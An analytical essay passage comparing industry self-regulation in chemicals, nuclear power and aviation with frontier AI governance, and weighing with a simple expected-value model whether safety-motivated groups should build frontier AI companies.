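The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, is an example of producers writing rules without penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

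It had six codes with over 100 management practices, covering subjects such as pollution and emergency planning. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" but didn't say by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to follow the codes.

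*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care worked, using the annual reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories must send the government. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members of Responsible Care, and they owned about a third of the facilities.

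A pound of arsenic is much worse than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. If a facility released *e* pounds of chemical *c*, and *w* was that chemical's weight, its total emissions were

E = Σ *w*<sub>c</sub> *e*<sub>c</sub>

They weighted each chemical by the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency rules, so a chemical with a one-pound limit got a weight of 1 and one with a 5,000-pound limit got 1/5,000. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and type of business. They scored each facility on the gap between its actual and predicted emissions, with higher scores for dirtier plants. They averaged each company's scores, giving larger facilities more weight, and measured how much the average fell from one year to the next.

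Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After allowing for size, starting level of pollution and other differences, members improved by 0.045 points a year less than non-members (standard error 0.014). When King and Lenox instead looked for changes within the same company as it joined or left, the gap was 0.070 (standard error 0.040), which could have been chance. They therefore warned against firmly concluding that membership made companies worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better.

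Pollution across the industry nearly halved over the period. At the company level, the yearly rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to companies outside it. They also admit that members might have looked dirtier because they reported emissions more carefully.

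Other researchers found problems with the method. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, pointed out that few companies changed their membership, which made the comparison within companies imprecise. King and Lenox had also estimated some plants' size from production figures that companies reported inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

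In the published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion about the programme than King and Lenox had. They studied 3,278 plants, tried to correct for which kinds of company chose to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that members had fewer accidents. Their main estimate was 2.99 fewer per 100 plants each year, a drop of 69%, though another method gave only 0.66 fewer.

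These results may be compatible, because an accident can destroy a company's own plant and kill its staff, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies can use advice from competitors when they already want to solve a problem, but advice doesn't give them a reason to pay for somebody else's safety.

Outside checks didn't clearly fix this. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents. The certificates covered companies' management systems and set no limit on emissions, which may explain the emissions result. The American Chemistry Council's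 *Protecting the Environment* reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants fell by 6% from 2017 to 2023, but it gives no figure for non-members, so the fall is weak evidence of whether the programme works.

Nuclear power is the strongest case for letting producers make the rules. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The companies that operated American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, and all of them joined. (They mostly ran reactors that others had built. But a frontier developer runs its own models, so the operators are the better comparison.)

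INPO sends teams to each plant about every two years. The teams include staff from other plants, who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO keeps its ratings confidential but shares them at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, so a poor rating is embarrassing. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one in the 1990s.

Proving that INPO caused this is harder than measuring the effect of Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a scheme at once, which leaves no outsiders to compare with. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. But King and Lenox cite a detailed study in which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful, and they list several advantages it had over Responsible Care. INPO had fewer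 members, and they competed less because the government regulated their markets. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown its assessments of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can legally examine any new airliner but has never had enough engineers to check every part. For decades it has authorised some employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to approve work on its behalf. This arrangement is the most direct test of relying on a producer's expertise, because Boeing's engineers knew its aircraft better than anyone else did.

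The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot, based on the reading from a single sensor. Late in the design, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, and some key FAA officials did not know. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings led MCAS to push two airliners into dives that their crews couldn't recover from, killing 346 people.

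Boeing had the knowledge to prevent the 737 MAX crashes. In 2015 one of its engineers asked whether one failed sensor could cause a problem with MCAS. But the company wanted to avoid changes that would require expensive pilot training. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported potential undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

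American airlines had an excellent safety record for years while the FAA delegated checks to producers' staff, so it would be wrong to rule out such checks entirely. Congress kept the system in its 2020 reform, but gave the FAA more control over which staff could act for it and forbade companies to interfere with their work. Other countries had also relied on the FAA's approval, but after the second crash, China and then many European countries banned the aircraft before the United States did. They could do this without Boeing's cooperation because they controlled their own airspace.

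### How outsiders got their leverage

HSB, Kelsey and the crash testers each either had something a company or its customers wanted, or did not need the company at all. Some of their methods would work better for AI than others.

In theory, insurance has an advantage when a disaster could cost more than the responsible company owns. Bankruptcy limits the company's loss to its assets, so it would spend too little on safety. For example, a company with $10 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage would expect to lose $10 million a year instead of $100 million. An insurer that had to cover all the damage would charge at least $100 million a year, and the company could lower the premium by becoming safer.

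This works only if the insurer can tell how safe the company is. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers are sometimes better than governments at collecting such information and creating incentives for safety. But Trout notes that insurers competing for customers have set premiums too low, and that insurers have encouraged policyholders to meet requirements only on paper or hide information. Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer pays for the damage. And it can't restrain a criminal who deliberately misuses a model.

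Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks a few major frontier AI developers should ideally get their catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual that they own together. He doesn't expect this to happen unless governments require it, and he would forbid a developer from using a "captive", an insurer it owns purely to insure itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend a less demanding option, in which governments buy frontier AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks.

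HSB could also inspect boilers because its customers owned them. A business that pays for a closed AI model doesn't have a copy to show an inspector. Its insurer could examine how the business uses the model, but would need the developer's permission to inspect the model itself.

For the same reason, buying the product works better for cars than for AI, where only open-weight models are available in nearly the way a car at a dealership is. Published ratings may also have less effect on AI companies. Car buyers are choosing their own risk of dying in a crash, but as Trout explains, customers put much less pressure on companies to prevent accidents that mainly harm other people, and catastrophic AI risks are mostly of that kind.

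Legal access doesn't depend on customers, and it is the only one of these methods that reliably covers a product before release. But the law gave the FAA far more access to Boeing than METR has to any AI company, and the FAA still missed the danger. Kelsey succeeded with weaker powers because she did the checking herself and insisted on an answer to each question.

### Why some producers' rules held

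One badly run plant could cost all of INPO's members money. Since 1975, federal law has made every reactor operator contribute to compensation if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The operators also share a mutual insurer that requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings. Another meltdown might also have led the public to demand that all their plants close.

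Chemical companies shared a reputation, but this was a weaker tie. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one company did more harm to others after a major crisis in the industry, and less harm after the industry set up a self-regulatory body. If that body protected members from the consequences of one another's accidents, it may also have given them less reason to demand improvement. King and Lenox similarly argued that a trade association can protect its members' reputations by changing how people see the industry, without dealing with the underlying problem.

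The regulator behind INPO mattered because competitors are poor at punishing each other. Competition law limits the penalties a trade association can impose, and members may hesitate to set a precedent that could be used against them. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to punish a company and know enough to judge when it deserves punishment. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of effective programmes.

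By this standard, the White House accord of September 2026 looks more like Responsible Care than INPO, because the developers that signed it regulate themselves and are not liable for one another's accidents. California's SB 53 adds fines, but each developer still chooses its own targets, much as chemical companies did under Responsible Care.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Boilers changed slowly enough for a committee to keep up. According to ASME, typical steam pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. The committee took three years to write its code, and the rules were still relevant when it finished. Frontier models improve so quickly that a detailed design code would be out of date before it was published. Legislators can instead regulate how companies manage risk, as California did. But Responsible Care also set rules for how companies managed risk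 without specifying what they had to achieve, and its results were disappointing.

An AI model may also threaten the public before anyone outside the company can use or examine it, whereas a car still in the factory hardly does. Crash tests and insurance through customers would come too late to address this danger. Medicines and nuclear reactors are better comparisons, because a company needs the government's approval before it gives an experimental drug to patients or starts up a reactor.

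The small number of frontier developers would make insurance harder but could make mutual oversight easier. Around 100,000 boilers were in service in the United States by 1890, so HSB could spread its losses and afford to lose a difficult customer. An insurer with five AI companies as clients could do neither. INPO benefited from having a small group of members who could watch one another closely. But an electricity company in Ohio lost nothing by explaining its mistakes to one in Georgia, because they served different customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and employees, so explaining their mistakes would give useful information to their rivals.

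Most of these industries also improved their rules after a disaster. Brockton, thalidomide, Three Mile Island, Bhopal and the 737 MAX each led to reforms, and cars were killing nearly 50,000 Americans a year when Nader published his book. The harm was terrible, but the industries survived and could correct their rules. There may be no such chance after the worst AI accidents that developers themselves warn about.

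Finally, nobody agrees on how to measure the harm that safety rules for AI should reduce. People can count boiler explosions and road deaths. Insurers still couldn't predict the rarest disasters. Fitch compared this task to predicting earthquakes and thought the wisest response was to inspect as well as possible. But insurers had plenty of smaller failures to learn from. METR's 44 documented incidents are a start, though nobody knows how many others companies have missed or not disclosed.

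King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because the law made chemical plants report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Such a study in AI would require developers to report failures and near misses in a standard form, including those that occur inside the company. Without such data, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a safety programme run by frontier developers was as successful as INPO or as disappointing as Responsible Care.

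## What the comparison implies for safety-motivated companies that build

People deciding whether to found, join or close a frontier company can't wait for such data. Outsiders have succeeded in setting norms, but building frontier models might still improve a norm's chances. A group that cares mainly about safety and is considering building for this reason has to weigh any improvement against the harm of adding another competitor.

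### When norm-setting justifies building

Take a single norm. Let p1 be the chance that it takes hold if there is a careful frontier developer, and p0 the chance if there isn't one. Let V be the norm's value and C the harm from the added competition, measured in the same units. Building for the sake of the norm is worthwhile if

(p1 − p0) × V > C

Whether building does more good than harm can depend heavily on p0. As an invented example, let p1 = 0.7, V = 100 and C = 30. If p0 = 0, meaning the norm has no chance without a careful developer, building has an expected benefit of 70 and does 30 in harm. If p0 = 0.5, the benefit is only 20, so building does more harm than good. Building breaks even at p0 = p1 − C/V = 0.4.

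Outsiders have set norms, so p0 is above zero, contrary to the claim that only frontier developers can set them. But even if outsiders had a 20% chance of establishing a particular norm alone, building would still be the better choice under these numbers.

The condition leaves out two things. First, a company can affect many norms while adding only one competitor. If it raised the chances of five norms by 0.1 each, and each was worth 100, the total gain would be 50. A defender could rely on many small effects, but would need evidence for all of them, not just one impressive example. Second, a company can change what a norm requires. If building raises a norm's chances from p0 = 0.2 to 0.7, the gain is 50. If the developer's influence also makes the norm 30% less valuable, the gain falls to 0.7 × 70 − 0.2 × 100 = 29, just below the cost. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047, for example, weakened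 the bill and perhaps made it easier to pass.

C is hard to estimate because other companies would race anyway. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky said that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He is probably right that they wouldn't slow down out of sympathy. But they might still hurry less with one fewer strong competitor, so his point doesn't show that C is small. C has probably grown as Anthropic moved from the back of the field to the front.

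### Why the cases don't settle p0

Several successes by outsiders suggest that p0 is well above zero. The EU's code didn't need a developer to volunteer first, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while Anthropic took no position. But Anthropic has existed since 2021, so these norms all developed while a careful developer was operating. Companies' existing safety frameworks had already shown that much of what the EU's code required was affordable. The cases are therefore evidence of what outsiders contribute alongside such a developer, but they don't establish what outsiders would achieve without one.

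A willing developer can affect what outsiders propose. In early 2023, before anyone had published a responsible scaling policy, Karnofsky wrote in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he wanted to help ARC and others work out safety standards that were "both protective and practical". He said some AI labs had shown significant interest in regulating themselves this way. ARC therefore had reason to think that the companies it was designing standards for would listen. Without such companies, it might have proposed something weaker, gone straight to legislators or given up.

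Datasheets and model cards came before Anthropic, but they took little effort to produce and hardly dealt with catastrophic risk. Outside AI, Congress tightened the rules on medicines without a careful drug company leading the way, but only after the thalidomide disaster. If p0 is high only because a disaster would eventually force governments to act, that is little comfort when the disaster might be irreversible.

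Successful proposals are also easier to find than ignored ones. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause did not lead to one, and at least 20 months passed before a leading developer accepted METR's argument for deeper access. An estimate of p0 based only on the successes will be too high.

Without Anthropic, the people who built it would have done something else. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined the company in late 2025 to help write Claude's constitution, writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns in a footnote that the comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff might be doing instead. Some might have made OpenAI more careful or strengthened METR or AISI, which would raise p0. Others might have made a rival's models more capable.

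The value of p0 varies by norm. By 2025 it was probably well above one half for publishing a safety framework, which governments had asked for in Seoul. It was probably much lower for giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which is expensive and awkward for a company and which no law required. Norm-setting is therefore a better reason to build if the group intends to adopt norms that other developers would resist.

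### The case for an early adopter

Defenders say that a company that adopts an outside proposal makes the proposal credible to rivals and proves to regulators that it is feasible. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a frontier company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that regulators could later make compulsory, and gather data on what advanced AI can do. Carlsmith adds that such a company can share evidence of danger credibly and support the right regulations. SB 53 fits this argument well because it mostly codified existing practice.

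However, the measures that a company can most easily adopt are also the ones that outsiders are most likely to win without the company. The gap between p1 and p0 should be largest for expensive norms, but those are the norms on which a company under commercial pressure is least reliable. Carlsmith says he is wary of arguments that depend on Anthropic taking good actions at a significant cost to its commercial success.

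Anthropic has made some real sacrifices. It held back the first Claude and restricted Mythos. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed in November 2026 that the company had delayed a training run. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. But none of these sacrifices stopped Anthropic from reaching the frontier, and it dropped its promise to pause before keeping it could have meant giving up much.

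### Whether a careful company becomes an ordinary lobbyist

Critics think commercial pressure gradually changes such a company's goals. Training frontier models is enormously expensive, and investors expect a return. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion and was losing allies in the safety movement.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how this can happen without anyone becoming cynical. Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and still believes that its leaders care deeply about the world. But people who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it took to justify any decision that might make Anthropic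 fall behind. If this account is right, p1 falls over time as the company becomes less willing to adopt demanding norms, while C rises.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is the critics' best recent evidence. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic used its access to policymakers to protect its business. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that the bill's unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court asked to block a model would have to consider the harm to the developer, but Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Hashim did credit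 the draft with good provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published ideas written as legislation. He said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like to become law, partly because some of the ideas were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that a weak draft can become the starting point for negotiations. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because a legislator who receives a draft from a leading developer will reasonably assume that the developer finds it acceptable.

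Still, an ordinary lobbyist would probably have sided with the rest of the industry more often. Anthropic supported SB 53, and it disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Its reputation also gives critics some power over it, because a company that had never claimed to put safety first would be harder to shame. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the leaked draft put the company on the defensive, and within days Anthropic promised to revise part of the text.

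Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best of the available options and still be inadequate. That seems a fair description. It also means that showing Anthropic is better than OpenAI isn't enough to justify founding Anthropic, because the condition compares a world with Anthropic to one without it.

### Whether it crowds out independent voices

A company that speaks for safety may also make it harder for people without a commercial stake to be heard. Karpf accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself and to entrusting Amodei with so much power. The companies' interests can also discredit their warnings. When Anthropic and OpenAI raised the alarm in September 2026, people asked what the companies had to gain, Global News reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound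 the alarm on AI safety*.

Hiring independent critics is a less visible form of crowding out. Carlsmith had written about AI risk for years before joining Anthropic. He agreed before he joined that anything he published about his work there would need the company's approval, though he could write freely about other subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He acknowledged that informal pressure could still affect what he wrote, and that having so many safety-minded people at one company might make others less willing to criticise it. In the same essay, he put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and said that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, which is evidence that critics who become employees can still speak out.

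Policymakers also still listen to outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, Yoshua Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents. In his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he writes that Altman and Amodei gave very similar speeches there. Bengio didn't need to run a frontier company to be invited, though few outsiders have his scientific standing. The chief executives' speeches didn't crowd out his warning, and their agreement may have made it harder to dismiss. Crowding out is a greater danger when a developer and outsiders want different things, as they did over the leaked bill.

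### Where safety researchers do the most good

In his essay, Bengio urges safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. He concedes that insiders have vastly more information and resources, but thinks their work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, which is a lot for a nonprofit but far less than frontier developers spend.

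Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and that governments won't have the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. Independent checks could change the companies' incentives. This is close to an argument that one more person at METR raises p0 by more than one more person at Anthropic raises p1. That claim is plausible because METR is tiny and Anthropic can easily replace people.

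Carlsmith replies that people inside a company can also help to restrain AI, for example by demonstrating good evaluations or sharing evidence of danger. He accepts that Anthropic already employs too large a share of the field's safety researchers, and says he is "biting the bullet" by adding to it because his work was best done there. Defenders can also point to Benton's career, since METR gained someone with recent experience at a frontier developer. But an employee's best choice doesn't settle whether the company should exist, and Carlsmith thinks some people do good work at companies that probably make the world worse.

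In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei could point to his calls for a slower pace and his proposed legislation as efforts to meet that duty. By Soares's standard, though, the leaked bill counts heavily against Anthropic, because its position was supposed to let it change those circumstances.

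### Staying behind the frontier

A careful company doesn't have to lead the field. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. Carlsmith says there is at least some evidence that early investors believed Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier. He thinks Anthropic was genuinely reluctant, because it took costly steps to hold back, but that its reluctance didn't last.

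Suppose that a company has somewhat less influence from behind, as Amodei believes. One that leads has p1 = 0.7 and C = 30, as before, while one that follows has p1 = 0.6 and C = 10. With V = 100, the invented net gains are:

| p0 | Leading | Following |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −20 | −10 |

Following comes out 10 ahead of leading in every row, because leading here adds 0.1 × 100 = 10 in influence and 20 in harm. The choice between them doesn't depend on p0, so a company can make it without imagining a world without careful developers. It depends only on whether the benefit of the extra influence from leading exceeds the harm from the extra competition.

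There is little evidence that leading adds much influence. OpenAI was quick to follow Anthropic's scaling policy even when Anthropic was small, and the Hugging Face incident helps explain why OpenAI matched the promise on embedded evaluators within days.

However, setting some norms requires being first. A company six months behind Anthropic would have faced the decision about Mythos after Anthropic had already made it. A company can also be too far behind to influence anyone, as IBM apparently was on transparency.

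Following may also be hard to sustain. Customers, investors and recruits prefer the best model, and Anthropic's history suggests that a company near the front will find reasons to go further. A company that chose to follow would need more than good intentions, perhaps a published limit that outsiders could check and that its executives couldn't change alone. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should perhaps at some point drop out entirely and turn to advocacy or publicly available safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

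### A second or third careful developer

Once one careful developer has shown that a safeguard is affordable, a second mostly confirms it. If the first raised a norm's chances from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second raised them only to 0.75, the second's contribution would be worth 5 on the earlier scale, and it would add another competitor. A second developer could still be useful where a norm needs a coalition, because legislators can dismiss one company as eccentric. But even the coalition that called for a slowdown in September 2026 did not get Washington to act faster.

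Each new safety-motivated company also tends to give people a reason to start another. OpenAI's founders meant it partly as a counterweight to Google, which owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its direction. Both groups intensified the race, though each could argue that it would be safer than the existing leader.

Making an existing developer more careful gives much of the same benefit without adding a competitor. Amodei thinks arguing inside someone else's company achieves little, and the researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 might agree. But outsiders can also apply pressure. The EU's code changed what several developers had to do, whatever their founders believed. If the aim is only to set norms, a new group would probably do better to strengthen such outside pressure than to found another frontier company.

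### Reasons for building that remain

None of this tests the other reasons for building. Anthropic originally argued that some safety research requires the strongest models, which could be true even if a company had no influence on its rivals. Carlsmith joined Anthropic mainly to help shape Claude's character, which he couldn't have done from a nonprofit. Amodei also cites medical and economic benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first. A group with p0 = 0.5 in the first example would need other benefits worth more than 10 to justify building.

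A safety-motivated company would also have to count harms beyond competition, including the chance that its own model causes a catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in one. He doesn't believe the medical and economic benefits currently justify anyone developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In his view, the only viable justification is that somebody else might build it anyway. That argument depends on what rivals and governments would do if a careful company stayed out, which we can't determine from the history of safety norms.
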